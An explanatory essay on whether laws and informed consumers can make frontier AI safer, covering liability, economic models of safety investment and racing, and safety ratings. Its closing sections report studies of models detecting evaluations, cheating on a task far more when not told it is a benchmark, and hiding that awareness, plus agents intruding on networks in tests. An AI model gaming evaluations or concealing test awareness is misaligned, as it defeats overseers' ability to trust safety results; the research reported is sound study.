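# Whether Legislation and Informed Consumer Choice Can Reduce AI Safety Risks

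## What is in dispute, and how a law or a customer could make AI safer

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Much of it depends on decisions inside a few companies about how long to test a new model, which faults to fix, and whether and when to release it. These companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Legislatures could in principle change these companies' decisions by passing laws, and customers could do so by learning which products are safer and buying those.

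People disagree about whether legislation or informed consumers would do much to make AI safer. The hopeful usually point to cars, food and aircraft, which they say became safer under a mixture of regulation and more demanding buyers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug companies do not compete by cutting safety, given how much they could gain from reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies pay for their failures, which keeps safety across the industry above a minimum level. AI has no such minimum yet, but perhaps it could get one. Booth (2025) states the hopeful view firmly in the title of a position paper, *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety*.

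An old objection to relying on consumers and governments for AI safety appears in an exchange on an internet forum. One participant observed that consumers and governments act as the safety regulators for cars, aircraft and computers, and that manufacturers mostly cater to them. Another replied that "mostly" was not good enough for AI, and that an AI project would become dangerous before it reached any consumer.

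The point about timing has held up rather well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how developers increasingly use such models for their own engineering and AI research, and outsiders can see very little of this use. One of these models could misbehave, or a thief could copy it, without any customer ever having used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

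These two objections affect laws and customers differently. Danger that arises before a product is sold is mostly a problem for customers, who have nothing to refuse yet, whereas a law can apply before the sale. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) gives the examples of medicines and nuclear reactors in the United States, which are banned unless a regulator judges the particular product safe enough. None of the five AI laws, bills and frameworks that Kaminski compared included true licensing of this kind. Speed is more of a problem for the law, and in the worst case it weakens both laws and customer pressure. Askell and colleagues argued that if AI advances in a sudden leap, or just very fast, the leading company may gain so large an advantage that it no longer depends on what customers think, and lawsuits may come too late to matter. In that case, they put more hope in measures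 that act before the harm, such as international oversight.

### What it means to call a harm a risk

Acting before harm occurs means treating AI as a risk, and Kaminski argues that this is itself a choice with consequences. Courts usually understand harm as something that has already happened to a person who can complain about it, whereas a risk is a possible future harm to a population. Risk is usually measured as the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do.

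Lawmakers who take this approach tend to assume that people will use the technology, so they try to fix it rather than ask whether anyone should use it at all. They do best with harms they can count. They often leave injured people without compensation, and they lose the steady information that court cases provide about what is going wrong. For the largest AI dangers, the approach is necessary because nobody wants to wait for the harm before the law acts. It is also awkward because, as Kaminski stresses, a danger that nobody has yet seen is hard to measure, and an AI catastrophe is a very clear example.

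### Who gets hurt

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that lawmakers have to know which harm a rule is meant to address before writing it. The paper sorts harms by kind, such as privacy and economic harms, and warns that the kinds overlap. Sorting harms by victim is more useful for judging whether laws and customers can make AI safer.

**Harm to the user** includes cases where somebody follows bad medical advice from a chatbot or comes to depend on it emotionally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI figures indicating that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is about a million people, based on the roughly 700 million weekly users behind the report's other estimates.

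**Harm to identifiable outsiders** falls on a particular person or organisation that never chose the product, such as the subject of a fake sexual image or a company whose network an AI system enters without permission. Such intrusions happened during several safety tests in 2026.

**Catastrophic risk**, which affects everyone, is the chance of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over an AI system.

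One fault can do more than one of these. Askell and colleagues use the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a brake problem. Bad brakes endanger both the driver who bought the car and pedestrians. A pedestrian's injury is an externality, which in economics means a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. The fake sexual image is a clear example of an AI externality, since the maker of the software and the person using it may both be satisfied.

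Catastrophe is a slightly unusual case because the buyer is among the victims. This gives buyers only a weak reason to insist on safety, since each bears a small share of the total damage and one cancelled subscription hardly changes the odds. A well-informed, frightened and rational customer could still choose a chatbot that writes better emails over a safer one.

### From the customer to the developer

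For a customer's choice to make AI safer, four things have to happen in order. The customer gets **information** about which product is safer. The customer makes a different **choice** because of it. The developer gains or loses **revenue**, then changes its **conduct** in response. Under ideal conditions, this works without any help from the law. Askell and colleagues, summarising the economics of product safety, say that if companies and customers both know exactly how much harm to expect from a product, and markets function well, companies should invest the right amount in preventing it.

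An AI developer knows what went wrong in training and how its model did on internal tests, but the customer paying for a subscription mostly does not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. George Akerlof's classic 1970 study of the problem concerned used cars, the bad ones being known as lemons. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which people decided whether to hand tasks to AI systems of hidden quality. Their choices improved over time, but they still used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Partial disclosure steered them away from the bad systems and improved results markedly, though even with full disclosure they delegated less than they should have. So information helps, at least where quality means performance on a task. It is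 unclear whether it helps as much with safety, since a system can perform well until it does serious harm.

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Medical advice from a chatbot is an example, because a person who recovers after a chatbot reassures them about a symptom cannot tell whether the advice was sound or lucky. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulations of a market for credence goods in which language models played both the experts and the customers. In the version where experts could commit to honesty through the prices they set, most chose prices that rewarded them for undertreating, and no model customer ever went to an expert.

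Human chatbot users have not walked away like that. They are more likely to err by trusting AI too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Users can also prefer a system that is less safe. The same report cites a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed much the same, so a customer comparing scores would not have seen the problem and might well have preferred the warm model.

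A customer who chooses a safer product can influence the developer who lost the sale only if that developer notices and attributes the loss to safety rather than price or speed. Business customers probably send a clearer signal, because an AI model's failures cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) builds an economic model based on this incentive, but it leaves out catastrophic risks.

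This suggests that customers have the most influence over everyday faults that they can see. Consistent with this, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds far less evidence that AI developers' incentives are distorted for product accidents, and for frequent small accidents generally, than for catastrophic ones. Slow harms such as dependence also fall on the user, but they are harder to see, and the user may not want to see them.

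### From the law to the developer

Legislation works through a longer series of steps. A **law** must place a **duty** on the developer, somebody must be able to **detect** a breach, and a **penalty** must follow, or at least look likely. A developer that would rather not comply changes its **conduct** only when all of these are in place. Many companies obey laws as a matter of course, without the threat of detection or a penalty, but it is risky to design a law that relies on this.

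The duty can be a rule to follow in advance, such as a required test, or it can be liability, a legal duty to compensate people for harm one has caused. For example, a court might order a developer to pay for a stranger's business records that its AI agent deleted. The law's great advantage over consumer choice is that it can make the developer pay for losses to people like this business owner, who had no say as a customer. The Center for AI Safety, in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, favours stronger liability partly because it gives companies a reason to prioritise safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that where an externality is large and outsiders can see little, disclosure alone will not restore the incentive to take care, so liability rules must do it.

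That seems right for identifiable outsiders if they can find out who hurt them, but often they cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that an AI harm can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on the model, and the user.

Liability has a different defect for catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a hypothetical model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. If its developer is worth $100 billion, the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. A developer that cares only about money would spend no more than that on removing the danger, although society would gain from spending up to $1 billion. A proposal in Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, calls this the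 judgment-proof problem and would have the frontier companies jointly cover whatever one of them could not pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that ordinary insurance would probably do little to fix the problem for the biggest developers, because they control such large assets. Some catastrophes would also leave no court able to hear the case.

### What would count as a meaningful reduction

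A law or a boycott meaningfully reduces a risk only if it leads a developer to do something it would not have done anyway, and that action makes harm less likely or less severe.

The standard for the first claim comes from the evaluation of public programmes. The National Academies, in *Decision Making for the Environment* (2005), define the causal effect of a regulation as the change in outcomes that would not have occurred but for it. If p is the chance of a harm in a given year and L is the damage it would do, the reduction is

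p₀L₀ − p₁L₁

where 0 marks the year without the law and 1 marks the *same* year with it. The comparison is not with the year before the law passed. This matters a lot for AI, because models keep getting more capable. The danger could rise after a good law passes, and the law could still have kept it from rising further. It could also fall after a useless one, because the developers had found a better safety technique on their own.

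A reduction in risk can be meaningful even if most of the risk remains. With the invented numbers above, a rule that cut the chance of disaster by a tenth would prevent $100 million in expected damage.

More safety activity does not always make AI safer. The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues that rules will almost certainly target the wrong things and so draw effort away from work that helps. It illustrates this with an invented manager who presses an employee to get a regulator's approval so that the company can launch its model. The story is not evidence and does not support a claim as strong as "almost certainly", but it does describe one way a law could greatly change a developer's conduct without reducing risk.

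Published documents settle neither claim. Several developers had already written safety frameworks, which are public documents on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, so a law that requires one may be followed perfectly without changing what companies do. The law might still stop a company from quietly dropping its framework later, which would count as an effect if it could be shown. A framework also describes only what a company intends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world. It attributes this to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, which also makes it hard to tell how consistently companies follow those practices. Honest test results don't settle the question either, because tests before release often fail to predict what a model does afterwards.

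Coglianese's *Evaluating Regulatory Performance* recommends measuring the problem that the rule was supposed to solve, with a research design as close to a laboratory experiment as possible. This looks feasible for harm to users. A researcher could compare how chatbots handle suicidal users in places with and without a law on the subject. Break-ins at outside companies can also be counted, if somebody reports them. But there are no catastrophes to count, and a law that covers every frontier developer at once leaves no unregulated developers for comparison.

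Legislators have already met this difficulty. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a May 2025 hearing, describes the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for now but potentially catastrophic. The committee saw a dilemma, because early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could make it too late to act. Evidence about this kind of harm therefore has to come from earlier in the process, before any harm occurs. A postponed release would be a good sign, as would a dangerous fault that an outside examiner found and the developer then fixed, provided that records show the company would otherwise have gone ahead.

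## How much safety developers supply when only profit guides them

A company that cares only about money will still pay for some safety, because accidents are expensive. A chatbot that gives bad advice can drive away customers or lead to a fine. Economists have modeled how much safety such a company would buy, with conflicting results on whether competition raises or lowers the amount.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models the everyday end of the problem. One company, the provider, supplies a large language model, and several competing firms build products on it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. A customer asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives legal advice that it isn't qualified to give, and the agency's reputation suffers. The companies make their decisions in this order:

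1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Every player tries to maximise profit and foresees what the others will do at later steps. Users and regulators are not players in this model, though they are in some others.

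### What a firm will pay for

Safety training needs data, such as examples of questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer. Accidents become rarer as the data grow, but each extra batch helps less than the one before. A firm therefore keeps adding data until the next unit would cost more than it saves. Tsoy's formula for this stopping point is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where

- k is the total amount of safety data behind the firm's product;
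- b is the accident penalty, meaning what accidents add to the cost of each unit sold when safety data are at their minimum;
- β is how quickly accidents fall as the data grow;
- A is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit goes up;
- λ is the price of one unit of safety data.

Suppose that β = 1 and bA/λ = 10,000. Then k is the square root of 10,000, so the firm stops at 100 units. That total includes the provider's contribution, which is always at least one unit, so the firm buys at most 99. If the price of one unit of data is 1, the data cost 100 and accidents cost the firm another 100. A 51st unit would save almost four times its price, but a 101st would save slightly less than its price.

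If a regulator doubles b, for instance by raising fines, k rises to about 141. A subsidy that halves the price of data has the same effect. A legal minimum of 80 units changes nothing, because the firm already uses more than that. A minimum of 150 forces the firm to use 50% more safety data, but raises the combined cost of data and accidents only from 200 to about 217, because the extra data prevent some accidents.

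Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Without it, a firm facing the higher minimum could save 17 by stopping at 100 and hoping that nobody checks.

### Paying for only part of the harm

The b in the formula covers only the accident costs that reach the firm. Suppose, as an illustration that is not from Tsoy's paper, that the firm bears just 1% of the harm and other people bear the rest. Then b falls to a hundredth of its old value, and k falls from 100 to 10. The firm's bill for data and accidents drops from 200 to 20, but the total harm from accidents rises from 100 to 1,000, of which other people bear 990. If the firm bore a tenth of the harm, k would be about 32, still less than a third of its original value.

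*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that as companies that use AI agents approach zero exposure to liability, their spending on checking what the agents do falls towards the lowest feasible level. Outside AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that studies of environmental damage strongly support the idea that companies take less care when they could never afford to pay for the harm, and that making them buy insurance can help.

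Tsoy finds that society should not always want more safety spending when consumers suffer harm that firms don't pay for. Safety training lowers a firm's costs, so the firm sells more. If some accidents will happen however much data the firm adds, more sales mean more of those accidents, and this can outweigh the benefit of preventing others. A tax or a ban would reduce use more directly than keeping the product less safe.

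### Competing firms and their provider

Tsoy's most encouraging result is that competition generally makes firms spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. A travel agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. This is a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because the customers have only moved from one agency to another.

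The size of this effect depends on how many firms there are and how similar their products are. If three firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), β is still 1, and each firm chooses 100 units, Tsoy's formulas imply that industry profit would be highest at about 77. What Tsoy calls market welfare, which is industry profit plus consumers' gains from the products, would be highest at about 110. In this example, competition therefore pushes firms above the best level for industry profit, but not quite to the best level for market welfare. Neither benchmark counts harm to consumers from accidents.

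More competitors do not always make AI safer. Each new firm takes sales from the others, so each of them has less reason to spend on safety, and the k in the formula falls.

The provider has a weaker incentive to provide safety than the firms do. In the main version of the economic model, it pays nothing when an accident happens, and it gains from safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for an AI model that needs less extra work. If the provider contributes 60 of the 100 units, each firm buys the other 40 and the total stays at 100. The firms save money, but their products are no safer unless the provider alone contributes more than 100. That can be worth doing in a large market, because one set of training data serves every firm.

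But the provider may still invest too little, even from the industry's point of view, because it pays the full cost of its safety training and bargaining gives it only part of what the firms save. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee.

Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, since the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability increases safety if better training can prevent most of the accidents in question. If it can't, the new liability mainly reduces the profits that make safety spending worthwhile.

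A legal minimum avoids some of these difficulties, and in this economic model it never reduces total safety. But a strict minimum could make the business unprofitable, and firms may then stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market. People would then lose a useful product, although perhaps nobody should sell a product that can't be sold profitably at a sensible level of safety.

### How a weak rule can backfire

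*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use. It proves that, in this model, a weak legal minimum on safety for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no minimum would.

In the simplest example, the developer brings safety up to 0.25 on an arbitrary scale, and the specialist then raises it to 0.50. They split the revenue evenly, and each makes a profit of about 0.19. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway or earn nothing. If they still split the revenue evenly, the developer's profit rises to about 0.25, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product's safety ends up at 0.49.

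A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 hardly matters, but any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 also lowers safety in this example, so a badly chosen one could cut the product's safety by almost a quarter.

Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the costs that Laufer and colleagues assumed and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The costs determine how the downstream company responds when the upstream company does less. In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety data costs the same, so a firm always tops up to its target of 100. The provider already knows that firms will fill any gap, so a legal minimum of 80 gives it no new reason to cut back. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, each further improvement costs the specialist more than the last, so without a rule the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has done. If the developer does less, the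 product is less safe and brings in less revenue, which discourages the developer from cutting back until the law forces the specialist to fill the gap.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training the model, so poor safety work costs it money. Laufer and colleagues have the companies agree on their shares before either invests.

Neither paper tests its assumptions on real companies. A bank with its own safety team probably works towards a target, as in Tsoy's model. A small app developer may well do the same modest amount of extra training whichever model it starts from, in which case the backfiring effect is a serious possibility.

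Both models give legislators reasons to regulate the company that trains an AI model as well as the companies that build on it. When Laufer and colleagues set a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubled from 0.50 to 1, and each company's profit rose from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each company would have liked to invest more if it could have trusted the other to do the same, and the law provided that assurance. This may be part of why some AI companies ask for regulation.

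### When the prize goes to the fastest

Tsoy's model covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophes. It also assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. That assumption seems fair for travel agencies but is much harder to defend for frontier developers, who may be competing for far larger gains.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which safety slows a team down. Each team has some level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each one chooses

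s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams and e is their enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Teams choose less safety in the larger race because a given cut improves a team's chance of winning equally in both races, but its own recklessness matters only if it wins, which happens less often against more rivals. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. Extra teams do not always add danger, though. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

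So competition can raise safety in Tsoy's model, because safety saves a firm money there, but usually lowers it in this one, because safety slows a team down. A frontier developer can be in both situations at once. Its business customers pay for a chatbot that won't embarrass them, while the developer rushes its next model to beat a rival. A company guided only by profit could therefore sell polite, reliable products while taking far too much risk with its most powerful systems.

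A more recent model tries to separate the desire to win from the problem of bearing only part of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three labs racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would wipe out all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, which is a third of the labs' total. Gan takes as a starting point, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, that the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These are assumptions and not forecasts. The useful part is how the danger changes when the incentives do:

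| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize, and each counts a third of the danger it adds | 75% |
| Labs race for the prize, but each counts all of the danger it adds | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps a lab win, but each counts a third of the danger it adds | 12% |
| One common speed, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff | 6% |

At the common speed, the same progress takes 69 months. Even this slower pace does not account for anyone outside the three labs, so it is only what the labs would choose if they could bind one another to it.

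Gan also tests a rule that makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, partly because the labs respond by taking computing power from their customers and raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. A law that requires more safety work without limiting the speed of capability research could therefore lose some of its effect.

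Competing developers do not always need a law to make them slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can last. But a disaster costs these firms only their own future profits, so they could keep racing at a level of risk that the public would find intolerable.

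People may also respond to a race less calmly than any of these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The volunteers were not running AI companies, and exploratory findings often fail to replicate. Still, the result casts some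 doubt on the idea that a bigger penalty reliably leads to safer choices, since these players bore all of the risk themselves.

The racing models also differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to what others do. Real developers watch one another and often change their plans, so the case for openness is probably stronger.

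## Safety ratings and warning labels for AI

AI developers can watch their competitors fairly closely, but customers see much less, so those who want the safest chatbot must rely mostly on what outside groups publish. The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, and from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents about films, games and apps.

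### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives AI companies school grades from A+ to F, twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from company documents, research papers, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. No company did better than a C+. These are the overall grades, with three of the six areas:

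| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The overall grade hides differences that matter to a buyer. Meta ranks fourth, but the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both score higher on current harms, which is probably the column a parent should look at. Somebody worried about losing control of AI would look at existential safety, where six of the nine companies fail and the highest grade is a D+, so they could rule out some companies but wouldn't find one to trust.

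The index also grades companies, not products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. Because the experts see mostly what companies choose to reveal, a careful but secretive company could get a worse grade than it deserves.

The institute hopes that the grades will embarrass companies into doing better, and there are small signs that this is happening. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition. Meta has since climbed from sixth place to fourth. But the July 2026 edition also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers.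 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. The threat of a bad grade didn't stop the companies from retreating, though they might have retreated further without the index.

Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on openness. Its 100 indicators include whether a company discloses its training data sources, how it tested for risks, and how people use the model after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

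The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies they had not scored before, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model, but in 2025 it did not.

A high score does not mean that a model is safe, because a company can be open about a dangerous product. Still, the index gives some evidence that a public rating can lead companies to disclose more, at least when somebody asks them directly. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and those companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A year later, however, the average score was almost back to its 2023 level of 37.

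AI companies that sell mainly to ordinary consumers are less open than those that sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four business-focused developers earned about five times as many points as the other nine for openness about the data, labor and computing power behind their models. Business customers may ask harder questions, or companies like IBM may have less to lose by answering them. Wan and colleagues think openness mostly reflects how much each company cares about it. They note that five of the biggest developers rank in the middle, as if each wanted to avoid the bottom but saw no reward for reaching the top. On many of the topics that companies are most secretive about, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to help.

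Common Sense Media rates individual products, mainly for their risks to children. In 2025 it rated Meta AI and the companion app Character.AI "unacceptable" for young people, Google's Gemini high risk, ChatGPT moderate risk, and Claude, which is for adults only, minimal risk. Its testers use the chatbots as a teenager might and record what happens, so its ratings are the most useful of the three for choosing a product. However, they cover very little besides harm to the user.

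All of these ratings also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 among the models behind the Stanford scores of December 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why using or testing a model may not reveal its faults

Customers can judge a chatbot's speed or writing style from experience, without relying on ratings. But safety is a credence good, which means that customers can't reliably judge it even after using the product. A year without an accident may mean that the product is safe or that the customer was lucky.

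Suppose one chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations and another once in 100,000. Someone who has ten conversations a day would have about a 31% chance of receiving dangerous advice within a year from the first chatbot, and about a 4% chance from the second. More than two thirds of users like this would therefore notice nothing wrong with the first chatbot in that year, although it is ten times as dangerous. Some of the others would follow the bad advice without realising it was bad.

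Using chatbots may even mislead people about the risks. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 Americans for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* and found that those who used chatbots more often trusted them more and saw less risk in them. The survey can't show that use creates trust, since people who already trust chatbots presumably use them more, but it provides no evidence that regular users become more alert to danger.

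Professional testers can find rare faults by running thousands of conversations, but the newest models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one of the Institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

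A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally. To check whether suspicion affected behavior, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by the model, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's results make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

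Reading what a model writes does not solve the problem either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the instructions calling the task part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test of one task, as peralice admits, but buyers should worry about a model that behaves better when it has reason to think somebody is measuring its behavior.

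In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests than in the real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

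These findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added mentioned agent behavior and so gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint about the test's purpose as well as its existence. If this explanation is right, a safety score depends partly on how well the model predicts what the tester wants to see. That makes the score a poor basis for comparing two products, since one model may score higher only because it predicts this better.

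### Restaurant grades and crash-test stars

People who favour safety ratings often point to restaurants in Los Angeles. In 1998 the county began giving them cards to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene when choosing where to eat. They also compared hospital records from Los Angeles and the rest of California for 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the cards had reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, so the restaurants themselves must have improved.

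This was about as strong as evidence for consumer pressure gets, with information changing customers' choices, then revenue, then the sellers' conduct. But a later study undermined the health result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more complete records and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the cards appeared, so illness would have fallen afterwards even without them. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

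The inspection scores did rise, but inspectors may also have become more generous once a grade could hurt a business. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined hygiene grading in ten places. Almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and a New York restaurant's score did little to predict its score at the next inspection. A rating can therefore change behavior while giving customers very little information.

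Cars provide better evidence that a rating can measure real differences in safety. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s and introduced star ratings based on them in the 1990s. Kahane (1994), a study for the national road safety agency, looked at fatal head-on collisions between cars whose drivers both wore seat belts. When the cars weighed the same, the driver of the one with a good test result was 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of the one with a poor result. There is no comparable evidence for AI safety grades. It is harder to show that the star ratings made cars safer, because new rules on airbags and wider use of seat belts were saving lives in the same decades.

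Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, doubt that compulsory disclosure works. They argue that lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to provide it accurately, and people have to notice, read, understand and use it. If any of these steps fails, so does the disclosure. People also see so many disclosures that they sensibly skip most of them. The argument applies strongly to a long technical report on an AI model, but less so to a letter grade in a window, which takes a second to read.

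AI ratings lack most of the advantages of a restaurant's hygiene grade. The experts behind the AI Safety Index mostly read about the companies they grade rather than inspecting them in person, as a hygiene inspector does. Users also have to look for a chatbot's rating, whereas diners see a restaurant's grade at the door. A chatbot can change between the test and the purchase, while a car on sale this year is much the same as the one in the crash test. A chatbot might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Cars usually can't do this, but for years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only then.

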